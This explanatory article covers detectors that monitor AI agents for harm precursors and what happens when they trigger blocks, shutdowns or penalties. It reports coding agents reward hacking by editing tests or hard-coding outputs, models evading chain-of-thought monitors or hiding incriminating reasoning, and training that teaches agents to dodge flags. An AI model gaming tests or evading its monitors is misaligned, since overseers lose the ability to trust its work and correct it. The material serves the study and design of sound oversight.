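# How agents change when a detector of harm precursors triggers interventions

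## What a precursor detector does, and why its flag rate can fall

A precursor detector is a program that monitors a learned agent for precursors, which are states or behaviours that tend to come before harm. A learned agent acts on its own, and its behaviour comes from training instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. For a robot, a precursor might be a grip that has begun to slip. For a coding agent (a language model that edits files and runs programs by itself), it might be an edit to a test file when the task was to repair something else. A precursor may do no damage itself, but it is useful because it comes while there is still time to step in.

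Detectors, also called monitors, can score an agent's actions, its activations (the numbers its neural network computes while it works), or its chain of thought (the reasoning text it writes before it answers or acts). *PrefixGuard* (2026) compares its monitor for language-model agents to a cockpit alarm, rather than the black box that investigators open after a crash. The monitor must score a run using only the part completed so far.

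The flag rate of such a detector can drop for several reasons, and in some cases the agent does as much harm as before. People who run the detector tend to watch this rate and are pleased when it drops, which is only sometimes justified.

### A coding agent with 10,000 episodes a week

Suppose a company runs a coding agent on 10,000 episodes a week, where an episode is one task from the first instruction to the final result. The company judges the agent's work by automated tests, so an agent that cannot fix a bug can still pass by deleting the test that exposes it. In 200 of the episodes, the agent tampers with the tests and ships broken code. This is reward hacking, which means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in how the task is graded instead of doing the task. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) distinguishes "test-oracle tampering", where the agent changes the tests or the expected outputs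 that define a correct answer, from "evaluation-harness tampering", where it alters the system that runs the tests.

The example is invented, but agents do behave this way. *Truthgate* (2026) cites results from ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that no agent can pass legitimately. Leading models often pass them anyway, for instance by modifying the tests. How often this happens depends heavily on the instructions. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 173,561 runs of a small coding model. When prompts told the model to get a pass by any means necessary, the study found shortcuts in 16% to 22% of the runs set aside for testing. The rate was about 1% when the tests were read-only and the prompt did not invite shortcuts. The 2% assumed here is plausible for ordinary work.

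The company's detector gives each episode a score, and the company picks a threshold. A score above the threshold is a flag. In a typical week the detector flags 180 of the 200 harmful episodes and 98 of the 9,800 harmless ones:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Harmless | 98 | 9,702 | 9,800 |
| Total | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

*Recall*, or the true positive rate, is the share of harmful episodes that the detector flags (180 of 200, or 90%). The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless episodes that it flags (98 of 9,800, or 1%). *Precision* is the share of flagged episodes that are harmful, or would have been without an intervention (180 of 278, or about 65%). About a third of the flags are false alarms, even though the detector flags only 1% of harmless episodes, because harmless episodes outnumber harmful ones by 49 to 1.

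Precision therefore depends on how common the harm is as well as on the detector, and it can be very low for rare harms. In the system card for GPT-5.5, the safety document published with the model, OpenAI reported that 0.01% of the coding-agent turns it sampled reached severity 3 on a 0-to-4 scale of misbehaviour. At that rate, the company's detector would raise about 100 false alarms a week for a single real case.

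A higher threshold reduces both false alarms and recall. To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers use the *AUC* (area under the curve), the chance that a detector scores a random harmful episode above a random harmless one. To calculate it, they pair every harmful episode with every harmless one, which here gives 200 × 9,800 = 1.96 million pairs. A pair counts as 1 if the harmful episode has the higher score, ½ if the scores tie and 0 otherwise, and the AUC is the average over all pairs. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

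When AUCs are close to 1, small differences between them can matter in practice. Jiang and colleagues compared their detector, with an AUC of 0.997, to two others with AUCs of 0.990 and 0.993. At a false positive rate of 1%, theirs caught 99% of shortcuts and the other two caught 91% to 93%. In the example, their detector would miss two harmful episodes a week, and the others would miss 14 to 18 each. These are laboratory figures from a small model, and they note that accuracy on deployed agents has not yet been measured.

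### Predicting and acting

When a detector is used only for prediction, it logs its score and does not affect the episode. The table above describes a detector used this way. The company could fill in the table's four cells only because it let all 10,000 episodes finish and then checked what each had produced.

A detector that acts triggers an intervention. It may shield, which means blocking a flagged action or replacing it with a safe one while the episode continues, or it may shut the agent down. During training, it may impose a penalty by reducing the training reward (the number that training pushes the agent to increase) when the score is high. Shielding and shutdown are both used on deployed agents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Auto-review, a second model that checks certain commands from the company's coding agent, blocks the ones it judges unsafe and notifies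 the agent. For its internal use of Astra, OpenAI also runs a monitor that pages people who can stop the work.

A detector that triggers interventions has to raise its alarm while the failure can still be prevented. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) studies this in vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. The study estimates a point of no return in each failed attempt, after which the robot can no longer recover, and counts an alarm as actionable only if it comes before that point. Before the point of no return, the predictor's AUC was 0.71 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.79), well above guessing but far below the 0.99s reported earlier. The predicted probability of failure rose as the chance of recovery fell, so when a detector is scored on whole episodes, part of its accuracy can come from predictions made too late to prevent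 the failure.

The same distinction came up earlier in hospitals. *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu, 2020) discusses a warning system that estimates every hour whether a patient will deteriorate within 12 hours. If the risk is above 5%, it alerts staff, who may start a rescue. Developers usually test such models on old records in which no alert fired. If a model makes one prediction per patient, it can prevent at most as many cases of harm as there are true positives in those records. It can't help the patients it misses, and some of those it flags will not respond to treatment. For the coding agent, the maximum is 180 episodes a week, but the detector could prevent far fewer if it mostly catches cases where a block comes too late.

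### Five reasons for fewer flags

The weekly count obeys an identity:

**flags = harmful episodes × recall + harmless episodes × false positive rate**

With the baseline numbers, 278 = 200 × 0.90 + 9,800 × 0.01. An equation of this form holds for any detector, provided that both kinds of episode include only those it scored. If the count falls, at least one quantity on the right has changed.

Say that some months later the detector raises 189 flags a week, about a third fewer. Each row below the baseline changes one thing and arrives at 189:

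| Explanation | Harmful episodes | Recall | False positive rate | Episodes scored | Flags | Harmful episodes without a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 200 | 90% | 1% | 10,000 | 278 | 20 |
| Less harm | 100 | 90% | 1% | 10,000 | 189 | 10 |
| Lower recall (evasion or drift) | 200 | 45.5% | 1% | 10,000 | 189 | 109 |
| Fewer false alarms | 200 | 90% | 0.09% | 10,000 | 189 | 20 |
| Fewer episodes scored | 200 | 90% of those scored | 1% | 6,800 | 189 | 78 |

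**Less harm** is the explanation people hope for when flags fall. Flags fall more slowly than harm because false alarms continue. In this example, harm has halved but flags are down by only a third, and an agent that never tampered would still draw 100 flags a week. Harm can also fall for reasons that have little to do with the agent's inclinations, such as a run of easy tasks. *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out that if the reward-hacking rate counted all attempts, a model too weak to pass any visible test would have a rate of zero, which is no evidence that it would avoid cheating if it could pass. The study therefore counts cheating only among solutions that pass. OpenAI kept the mix of tasks equal when comparing GPT-5.5 with its predecessor by starting both from the same points in earlier coding sessions.

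**Evasion** is a fall in flags without a matching fall in harm, because harmful behaviour has changed in ways the detector misses. It need not be deliberate. If the detector relies on edits to test files, an agent might leave those files alone and instead write code that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected answers. The code would be as broken as before, but there would be no edits to flag. Something close to this happened when Jiang and colleagues used a word-based detector's score as a penalty.

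**Drift** lowers recall even without pressure on the agent. It happens when harm starts to take forms that the detector's builders never saw, for example because the company switches to a new model or takes on a new kind of customer. OpenAI estimated this effect for its coding-agent monitor, a language model that works from written descriptions of known misbehaviour. It removed the description of one category at a time and reran the monitor on examples from that category. Of the cases that the full monitor had rated severity 3, 95% still scored at least 2, but fewer than half still scored 3. OpenAI's human reviewers mainly read transcripts rated 3 or 4, so more than half the cases of a new kind of serious misbehaviour could fall below the usual threshold for human review.

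**Fewer false alarms** lower the flag rate and save reviewers work, but they don't change the amount of harm. Engineers may have improved the detector, or the agent may have dropped a harmless habit that used to trigger it, such as tidying the layout of test files. The false positive rate can also differ between two models under the same detector. When GPT-5.5 appeared to fabricate facts more often than its predecessor, OpenAI suspected that removing personal details from conversations was creating false positives, possibly at different rates for the two models. A difference in the other direction would make the newer model appear to fabricate less often even if it didn't.

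The number of flags may fall because **fewer episodes are scored**, which is the most mundane explanation and the easiest to check. Perhaps the company cut the monitoring budget, or a new tool stores its logs outside the detector's coverage. In either case, dividing flags by scored episodes still gives 2.78%, unless the unscored episodes differ from the rest. Coverage can also increase. With Astra, OpenAI added misalignment monitoring to all external use in which the model operates tools, which could raise the number of flags with no change in behaviour.

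Reading the flagged episodes would reveal a drop in false alarms, because 180 of the 189 flags would be real. It would not distinguish halved harm from halved recall. If harm had halved, reviewers would find 90 harmful episodes and 99 harmless ones; if recall had halved, they would find 91 and 98. The two cases differ mainly in the 9,811 unflagged episodes, which would include 10 harmful ones if harm had halved and 109 if recall had.

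The same question applies to published flag rates. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI reported that a monitor reading chains of thought flagged deception in about 4.8% of responses from its earlier model o3 and about 2.1% of those from gpt-5-thinking. On a separate validation set, the monitor had a precision of 81% and a recall of 84%. If those two figures held for o3's traffic and the false positive rate stayed the same, recall would have had to fall to about 26% for the same amount of deception to produce the lower flag rate. A drop that large is possible but seems unlikely, especially since deception also fell from 47% to 17% in OpenAI's tests on coding tasks. Most of the decline in flags therefore probably reflects less deception.

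Astra's lower flag rate is harder to interpret. On a matched set of internal coding tasks, OpenAI counted about 53% fewer flags at severity 3 or above for Astra than for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company's monitor judged misbehaviour from the chain of thought, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. Harm and recall may therefore both have fallen. Some of the improvement looks genuine, because OpenAI's evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes largely from tests that instructed it to, and in simulated workplaces, where the company counted bad outcomes, Astra's rate was 3.4% against 18.8% for Sol. But the published figures do not show how much of the 53% drop comes from less harm and how much from lower recall.

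### What changes once flags have consequences

All this is difficult enough with a detector that only writes to a log. Connecting it to interventions adds three problems.

Interventions change the agent's behaviour. When a coding agent is blocked, it tries something else, and the rest of the episode differs from those in the old records. Penalties go further and change how the agent behaves in every later episode. A recall of 90%, measured before the detector triggered interventions, may therefore no longer apply. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys the general case, in which deploying a predictor changes the data it is applied to.

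An intervention censors the outcome it prevents, so nobody can observe that outcome. Let W be 1 for an episode with an intervention and 0 for one without, and let Y⁰ and Y¹ be the outcomes the episode would have without and with it. The company's records contain Y = (1 − W)Y⁰ + WY¹, so Y⁰ is missing for every flagged episode. If every block works, the 180 episodes that would have caused harm and the 98 false alarms all end without harm, so the company can no longer tell them apart by their outcomes.

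Training can also push an agent to evade the detector. If the agent is penalized for high detector scores, it can lower them by no longer tampering with tests or by tampering in ways the detector scores as harmless. Tampering still earns the reward for a passing grade on tasks the agent cannot solve. Blocking during training can have the same effect without a penalty, because an episode that ends in a block usually earns less reward.

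## Choosing precursors and recording a baseline before the detector acts

Much of what goes wrong after a company connects a detector to interventions results from earlier choices about which precursors to detect, how to label the training examples, and whether to measure the harm before the detector could affect it.

### Necessary steps, routes and symptoms

In the example, the harm that matters is broken code that ships with a passing grade. It usually starts when the agent fails to find a real fix. A precursor can then relate to the harm in different ways:

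```
Necessary step   no fix found → submits patch → broken code ships

One route        no fix found → edits tests → broken code ships
                 no fix found → hard-codes outputs → broken code ships

Symptom          no fix found → edits tests → broken code ships
                 no fix found → writes "temporary workaround"
```

Every patch goes through submission, so a block there stops the harm however the agent produced the patch. But all 10,000 episodes include a submission, so a detector there has to tell broken patches from sound ones, which is about as hard as grading the work properly.

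Editing the tests is easier to spot and does cause harm, but the agent can get the same grade by hard-coding the expected outputs. If the company blocks every test edit and the agent switches to hard-coding in half of the 200 harmful episodes, 100 broken patches still ship.

The comment "temporary workaround" doesn't contribute to the harm, but it may predict it well. Suppose it appears in 150 of the 200 harmful episodes and 50 of the harmless ones. A detector that looks only for the comment would have 75% recall and 75% precision. If the agent stops writing such comments, flags fall from 200 to zero, but the company still ships 200 broken patches a week.

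A symptom can still be a useful trigger. If the company shuts down every episode where the comment appears before the patch ships, it could prevent up to 150 harmful outcomes a week for as long as the comments keep appearing, but deleting the comment and letting the episode continue would prevent none. Penalizing the comment gives the agent a reason to leave it out. When Jiang and colleagues penalized a word-based detector's score, the shortcuts the detector then missed were largely free of comments.

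It is safer to define harm by its result. If the company defines harm as tampering with tests, then editing tests is a necessary step by definition, and blocking the edits brings recorded harm to zero while hard-coded patches keep shipping.

Closing one route to a shortcut can work very well or hardly at all, depending on how strongly the task and its instructions push the agent towards other routes. When the small model studied by Jiang and colleagues could edit the tests, 16.3% of runs contained a shortcut, and 98.2% of its shortcuts on the test problems involved editing the tests. When the tests were read-only, 21.6% of runs contained a shortcut. That comparison exaggerates the problem, because the model was told in the read-only prompt that printing the expected outputs counted as success. Without such a statement, the rate was about 1%.

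### Goodhart's law

The disappearing comment is a case of Goodhart's law. In a 1975 article on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once people put pressure on it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this happens. In the regressional variant, the proxy measures the goal imperfectly, so selecting for the proxy also selects for its errors. In the extremal variant, the relation between proxy and goal changes at extreme values. In the causal variant, the proxy correlates with the goal but does not cause it, so changing the proxy may not change the goal. In the adversarial variant, someone games the proxy.

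The causal variant is the one that makes symptoms risky. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a reward model may learn to favour length, and selecting for its score then produces longer answers that are no better. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) gives an example from coding. Unit tests tend to accompany correct code because careful development produces both, but a language model can write passing tests without that care.

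None of this requires an agent that sets out to deceive. *Scaling Laws* left aside the adversarial variant, which does, because the models it used were too weak for it. OpenAI's tests suggest that this reason no longer holds, since GPT-6 Astra could evade monitors when instructed to.

The damage also depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, meaning how often very large errors occur, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They call Goodhart's law weak when further optimization stops helping and strong when it does harm, and long tails make the strong form more likely. In a detector, the worrying errors are harmful episodes that score near zero. A few of these barely lower measured recall, but training is likely to push the agent toward them if high scores are penalized.

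### Gaming and improvement

Researchers in *strategic classification* study the same problem with people. When a lender, employer or school uses a classifier to judge people, those people change the features it measures. Some changes improve the quality the classifier is supposed to track, while others, called gaming, improve only the classifier's result.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, ask when an evaluator can get people to choose improvement. A person divides a fixed budget of effort among several activities, with effort xⱼ going to activity j. The evaluator cannot see the effort, only features such as test scores:

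**Fᵢ = fᵢ(Σⱼ αⱼᵢxⱼ)**

Here αⱼᵢ is how much a unit of activity j counts towards feature i, and fᵢ is an increasing function with diminishing returns. In their example, a student can study, cheat on the test or copy the homework. If a unit of studying counts 2 towards both the test and the homework, and a unit of either kind of cheating counts 3 towards one of them, cheating is the quickest way to raise either mark alone. But replacing a unit of studying takes 2/3 of a unit of each kind of cheating, or 4/3 in all, so a teacher who weights the two marks suitably can get the student to put all their effort into studying. If a unit of cheating counted 5, the replacement would take only 2/5 + 2/5 = 0.8 units, so no grading rule that rewards higher marks would get the student to study.

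In general, let κ be the least total effort, across any mix of activities, that raises every feature at least as much as one unit of effort on the desired activity. If κ is below 1, agents put no effort into the desired activity under any rule that rewards higher features. If κ is 1, rewarding a weighted sum of the features is enough to induce it.

This is a reason to run several checks on the coding agent's work, all of which a genuine fix would pass. The agent might game a hidden test suite, a search for hard-coded outputs or a review of test edits individually, but gaming all three could easily take more work than fixing the bug. The argument fails on tasks the agent cannot solve, where the best possible result is an honest failure.

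Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, turn the distinction between gaming and improvement into a definition. A person with features x faces a classifier f and chooses the change a that maximizes f(x + a) − c(a; x), the classifier's output minus the cost of the change. Let Y be the quality of interest, which for the coding agent could be 1 if the code works and 0 if not. The improvement that f induces is

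**I(f) = E[Y after people respond to f] − E[Y]**

where E is the average over the population. If I(f) is positive, the classifier encourages improvement; otherwise it encourages gaming. Their example is an employer who favours applicants with many open-source contributions. If contributing builds skill, applicants who respond become better engineers. If skilled people just happen to contribute more, the extra contributions leave everyone as skilled as before.

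Miller and colleagues show that a detector of symptoms doesn't always lead to gaming. In their example, a cause X raises quality Y, which raises a symptom Z, and the classifier rewards only Z. The cost function for changing X by a₁ and Z by a₂ is ½(C₁₁a₁² + 2C₁₂a₁a₂ + C₂₂a₂²), scaled so that C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂² = 1. The best response changes Z by C₁₁ and X by −C₁₂, which raises quality by −C₁₂. If C₁₂ is 0, people fake the symptom and quality doesn't change. If C₁₂ is −0.5, changing the cause and the symptom together is easier, and quality rises by 0.5. Whether a symptom invites gaming therefore depends on how hard it is to fake as well as on its place in the causal diagram. Deleting a comment takes almost no effort, but it is hard to make broken code pass freshly generated tests without repairing it, even though failing those tests is only a symptom of being broken.

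They also prove that reliably designing classifiers that induce improvement requires causal knowledge. Suppose you know which variables are causally linked but not in which direction, and you have a procedure that finds an improvement-inducing classifier whenever one exists. For each link, you could treat one variable as the target and assume that agents can feasibly change only the other. The procedure succeeds only if that other variable is a cause of the target. Running it once per link would therefore reveal the direction of causation in every link, which observational data alone generally can't do. The proof assumes that changing a cause can always improve its effect on average.

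So the company can't pick its precursors from logs alone, no matter how many logs it has. It can run an experiment, such as making test files read-only on a random share of tasks and using hidden tests to count the broken patches agents still produce.

The definition of improvement carries over to a trained agent unchanged, since it does not matter who or what makes the change. The assumptions about behaviour fit less well:

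- People are supposed to pick the best response, or nearly the best. Training only strengthens behaviour that the agent happens to try, so it can miss a profitable way of gaming for a long time. An agent whose weights no longer change can adapt only within an episode.
- People need some idea of how the classifier works, and *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) studies what they do when they know it only in part. An agent in training needs no such idea, because differences in reward push it in the right direction anyway. Keeping the detector secret therefore protects little once its score affects the reward.
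- Costs and budgets stay fixed in these models. The nearest equivalents for an agent are its limits on text and turns, plus how rarely it produces a given behaviour to begin with. That rarity does not stay fixed: a shortcut that was rare becomes common after training has rewarded it a few times. This seems to me the weakest part of the analogy.
- Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that the evaluator knows how effort turns into features. For a large neural network, nobody has that table.

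### Labelling attempts instead of successes

Training and testing the detector also requires deciding which examples count as harmful. Failed shortcuts are hard to label. For example, an agent may delete the test that exposes its bug but still fail because another test catches the bug.

Jiang and colleagues built their dataset to find out whether the treatment of such cases matters. Their agent, Qwen3-8B, had up to three turns to solve a programming-contest problem, and 12 hidden test cases per problem showed whether its code really worked. A second language model judged whether the final files contained a shortcut, such as tampered tests or hard-coded outputs. Any run with a shortcut counted as an attempt. It counted as a success only if it also passed the visible tests and failed the hidden ones. The researchers then trained the same detectors on each kind of label and tried them on new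 problems. These are the AUCs for problems with editable tests:

| What the detector uses | Trained on successes, ranking attempts | Trained on attempts, ranking attempts | Trained on successes, ranking successes | Trained on attempts, ranking successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations while the agent writes code | 0.650 | 0.981 | 0.968 | 0.721 |
| Activations from rereading the finished files | 0.133 | 0.998 | 0.927 | 0.819 |
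| Activations after a question about honesty | 0.149 | 0.990 | 0.882 | 0.815 |
| Words in the files | 0.331 | 0.946 | 0.789 | 0.676 |

The activation-based detectors had AUCs of 0.133 to 0.650 for attempts when trained on successes, and 0.962 to 0.998 when trained on attempts. At an AUC of 0.133, which is far worse than guessing, a randomly chosen run without a shortcut scored higher than a randomly chosen attempt about 87% of the time.

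The training labels probably explain the reversal. Only 294 of the 11,003 tampering attempts in the training runs with editable tests succeeded, so the other 97% carried the same label as honest work. A detector trained on these labels can easily learn to treat tampering with tests as a sign of a harmless run.

The figures for ranking successes are based on little data, since the test set had only 333 successes with editable tests and 80% of them came from three problems. The result for attempts is better supported because it draws on 2,478 attempts across 155 problems, and a weaker form of the reversal also appeared with a second model, Llama-3.1-8B. The gap was much smaller with read-only tests, where 79% of attempts succeeded, so success labels seem to do the most harm when most attempts fail.

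Interventions create that situation on purpose. Suppose the company connects its detector, every block works, and the agent otherwise behaves as before. It still attempts to tamper in 200 episodes a week, but 180 of these end in a block:

| | Success as the label | Attempt as the label |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful episodes | 20 | 200 |
| Of these, flagged | 0 | 180 |
| Recall | 0% | 90% |
| Precision | 0% | 65% |

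Every success left in the data is one that the detector missed, so the detector looks useless when judged by success labels, even though it works as well as it did the week before.

Labelling attempts takes more judgement than checking whether code works. In the dataset, a second judge model agreed with the first on 95.9% of the runs it reviewed, and a human auditor, with help from a language model, agreed on 97.0% of 305 runs. The judge labelled runs using only the final files. Blocked edits never reach those files, so once a detector starts blocking edits, the company has to save and label the blocked actions. It should also keep counting successes to measure damage.

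In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned one copy of a model on examples of reward hacking and another on ordinary instructions, then trained a detector to tell the copies' activations apart. They labelled each text only by which copy wrote it, so they didn't need to judge individual runs to train the detector, and blocking cannot corrupt the labels. But this method also labels every harmless answer from the first copy as hacking, and a company would still need to label behaviour to learn how well the detector works on its own agent.

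### Running the detector silently

Before the detector triggers any interventions, the company can run it *silently*, logging flags that nobody acts on. The baseline week in the running example was a silent run.

However, a silent run lets the harm happen. With code, the company can count broken patches without shipping them by holding patches back until the hidden tests finish. For irreversible harm, it would have to use a sandbox or simulation. The baseline would then describe the agent's behaviour there, which may differ from its behaviour at work.

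The run should leave the company with these records:

- The amount of harm, measured without the detector. The company can run hidden tests on every patch or on a random sample, and reviewers should not see the scores. If they read only flagged episodes, the 20 harmful episodes without a flag never turn up and recall appears to be 100%.
- Recall and the false positive rate, with the counts behind them. Catching 180 of 200 harmful episodes gives a 95% confidence interval for recall of about 85% to 93%. If the company checks only a random 1,000 episodes, it can expect about 20 harmful ones, and catching 18 of those gives an interval of about 70% to 97%. A later fall to 75% could go unnoticed.
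- The full distribution of scores, separately for harmful and harmless episodes. If the threshold is 0.5 and typical harmful scores slide from 0.95 to 0.6, recall may hardly move, but the company has an early warning.
- The readings of a held-out detector on the same episodes, including how often it agrees with the one that will act, so that the company can recognise a later divergence.
- The conditions of the run: the model version, prompts, tools, mix of tasks and number of episodes scored.

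The baseline should account for the mix of tasks, because a detector's recall can vary with the kind of task. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) tested six language models as detectors of reward hacking on examples from several public datasets. The best reached an AUC of 0.962 overall. Yet for the four strongest models with complete results, recall was 25 to 28 percentage points lower on the two datasets of long, tool-using runs than on the others. The datasets differ in many ways besides length and tools, so the cause is unclear. If a customer brought in more long tasks, the company's overall recall could fall with no change in the agent, and only a baseline for each kind of task would show why. The same threshold can also produce very different false positive rates in different models. At a threshold of 0.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite flagged 2.2% of clean examples and GPT-5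 Nano flagged 35.3%.

A week is long enough to record a baseline when harm occurs in 2% of episodes. If harm occurred in one episode in 10,000, running the detector for a year without letting it act would yield about 52 cases, and the company would probably have to rely on staged ones.

### Why good predictions may prevent little harm

Even a careful silent run measures only prediction, so its 180 true positives are an upper limit on what blocking could prevent. Schuler and colleagues show that estimating the harm prevented also requires ρ, the risk of harm with the intervention divided by the risk without it. If ρ is the same for every case, the intervention prevents (1 − ρ) × true positives. With ρ = 0.5, the company would prevent 90 broken patches a week, and a detector with more true positives would prevent more harm.

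But ρ is unlikely to be the same for every case. Suppose that, if blocked, the agent would find a real fix in 110 of the 200 harmful episodes and hard-code the outputs in the other 90. Detector A flags 90 of the 110 episodes where blocking would lead to a real fix, and all 90 of the others. Detector B flags all 110 and 40 of the others. A has better recall, 90% against 75%, but blocking on A's flags prevents 90 broken patches, while blocking on B's prevents 110. A silent run cannot measure this difference because nobody blocks anything during it.

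Timing can have a larger effect still. Schuler and colleagues simulated patients as objects drifting along a line, pushed steadily to the right and buffeted at random. Crossing a certain point counted as the bad outcome. The treatment was a push to the left, which came too late if the object was already moving fast. They compared a model's results on records without treatment to a simulated trial with 1,000 patients in each arm:

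| Risk threshold | Alerts in old records | True positives in old records | Outcomes prevented in the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 908 | 702 | 606 |
| 0.4 | 435 | 348 | 74 |
| 0.6 | 136 | 98 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 21 | 13 | 27 |

On the old records, the threshold of 0.4 had slightly better precision than 0.2 (80% against 77%). In the trial, it prevented about an eighth as many outcomes, presumably because its alerts came later. The 27 prevented outcomes in the last row exceed the supposed maximum of 13, which looks like chance variation between the arms. The paper also says the old records cover 500 patients, which cannot be right if 908 of them had a first alert, so the exact ratios may be unreliable. But the drop in prevented outcomes between the first two rows is too large for this error to explain, since the trial produced about as many alerts as the old records did (907 and 495).

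A detector that scores every step can alert more than once for the same patient. Once a real alert leads to treatment, what follows differs from the old records, so later alerts in those records describe events that would not have happened. On real hospital data with a threshold of 4%, counting every hour separately gave 406,987 alerts with a precision of 7%, while counting only each patient's first alert gave 61,753 with a precision of 14%. Schuler and colleagues recommend counting only first alerts, because the system cannot affect a patient before then.

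The company can likewise count the first flag in each episode. For a fixed agent, that count should stay about the same after the detector starts blocking, but it may change for an agent that is still learning. Training carries the effects of a block or penalty in one episode into the next, including the part before any flag, whereas patients do not learn from earlier patients' alerts. The ceiling of 180 fails for the same reason. A penalty might also discourage tampering in the 20 episodes that the detector misses, or it might teach the agent to make the other 180 look like those 20.

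## Choosing between blocking, shutdown and penalties

Training can teach an agent to avoid harm or only to avoid flags. Which one it learns depends partly on how much reward follows a flag, which action that reward is assigned to, and whether the episode is used for training at all. Two companies could block the same commands with the same detector and end up with very different agents because their training logs record blocks differently.

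### What a flag costs the agent

Suppose the coding agent can do a task by a safe route, which earns a reward of 2, or a harmful route, which earns 9 if the detector doesn't flag it. The detector flags the harmful route with probability q, and we assume for now that it never flags the safe route. Training favours the route with the higher average reward, so it favours the harmful route whenever that route's average reward is above 2.

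If a flag only substitutes the safe action, a flagged attempt still earns 2, and the harmful route averages 9(1 − q) + 2q = 9 − 7q. The other two rows below follow in the same way:

| After a flag | Average reward of the harmful route | It pays while | At q = 90% | At q = 45.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The safe action replaces the harmful one | 9 − 7q | q < 1 | 2.7 | 5.8 |
| The episode ends with reward 0 | 9 − 9q | q < 7/9 | 0.9 | 4.9 |
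| The episode ends with reward −5 | 9 − 14q | q < 1/2 | −3.6 | 2.6 |

At the detector's original recall of 90%, the harmful route is worthwhile for the agent under substitution, but not under shutdown or the penalty. If recall falls to 45.5%, as in the earlier evasion example, it is worthwhile under all three.

A recall of 90% is also an average over different kinds of harm. Suppose the detector catches 175 of the 180 episodes in which the agent edits tests, but only 5 of the 20 in which it hard-codes the outputs. Then q is 25% for hard-coding, and the agent earns an average of 7.25, 6.75 or 5.5 from it, depending on the intervention. If some kind of harm goes undetected often enough, none of the interventions removes the incentive. Raising the penalty to c lowers the break-even point to 7/(9 + c), but never to zero.

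The penalty also has to outweigh whatever reward the agent keeps. If the company subtracts 5 but lets the episode finish, the agent earns 9 − 5q from the harmful route, which is 4 even when the detector catches every attempt.

These thresholds assume that the agent has a safe route worth 2. On a task it cannot solve, honest work may earn 0. In that case, the harmful route has the higher expected reward under shutdown for every q below 1, and the penalty of 5 deters it only when q is above 9/14, or 64%. Tampering in the running example usually starts on such tasks, so the company should give some reward for an honest report that the agent found no fix. A reward of 1 would lower the break-even point under shutdown to 8/9, just below the detector's recall.

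With a perfect detector (q = 1), substitution makes both routes earn 2, so the reward gives the agent no reason to stop attempting the harmful one. Shielding alone can therefore prevent all the harm without lowering the flag rate, and a company that watched only the flag rate would conclude that its shield was failing.

### Which action gets the credit

Reinforcement learning, or training by reward, usually treats a task as a *Markov decision process* (MDP). An MDP has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a probability P_S(s′ | s, a) that action a leads from state s to state s′, a reward R(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent's policy π(a | s) is the probability that it chooses action a in state s. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return:

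**J(π) = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …]**

For the coding agent, a state is the session so far and an action is a command. An MDP assumes that every command the agent chooses runs. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) drops that assumption. Its *modified-action* MDP adds a function P_A(a | π, s), the probability that the environment receives action a in state s when the agent's policy is π. This probability equals π(a | s) in an ordinary MDP but differs from it once a detector blocks commands. P_A can depend on the whole policy as well as on the chosen action, so the model covers a supervisor who reads the agent's activations and lets it proceed only if they look acceptable.

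Suppose the agent proposes to delete a test and the shield runs the test instead. The training log can credit the reward to either action. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends crediting the executed action, since the learner would otherwise associate outcomes with actions that never happened. But the training data then contains no blocked deletions, only those that got past the detector, each with a reward of 9.

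The same thing happens with shutdown if the log records the 0 as the result of the command that stopped the episode. The thresholds of 7/9 and 1/2 hold only when the learner attributes the outcome to the action the agent proposed.

The company might instead leave flagged episodes out of training. The remaining harmful episodes would be the ones the detector missed, again with a reward of 9 each, so training would reinforce harmful behavior that the detector misses. Orseau and Armstrong (2016) warn in a footnote to *Safely Interruptible Agents* that removing interrupted histories is likely to introduce a bias.

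### Algorithms that ignore interventions

Orseau and Armstrong wanted agents that do not learn from interruptions. In their example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so the robot earns 0. Outdoor work therefore earns at most 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although nobody meant to discourage it from going out.

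An agent is *safely interruptible* if interruptions during training leave no lasting mark on what it learns. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) puts the condition simply: the expected value of the learned policy is the same whether or not interruptions occurred. In Orseau and Armstrong's formal version, an interruption temporarily replaces the agent's policy π with another policy π_INT:

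**INT(π) = θI · π_INT + (1 − θI) · π**

Here I is the probability that the current situation calls for an interruption, and θ is the probability that the interruption then takes effect. The agent is safely interruptible if π approaches the best policy for a world without interruptions, even as θ rises towards 1.

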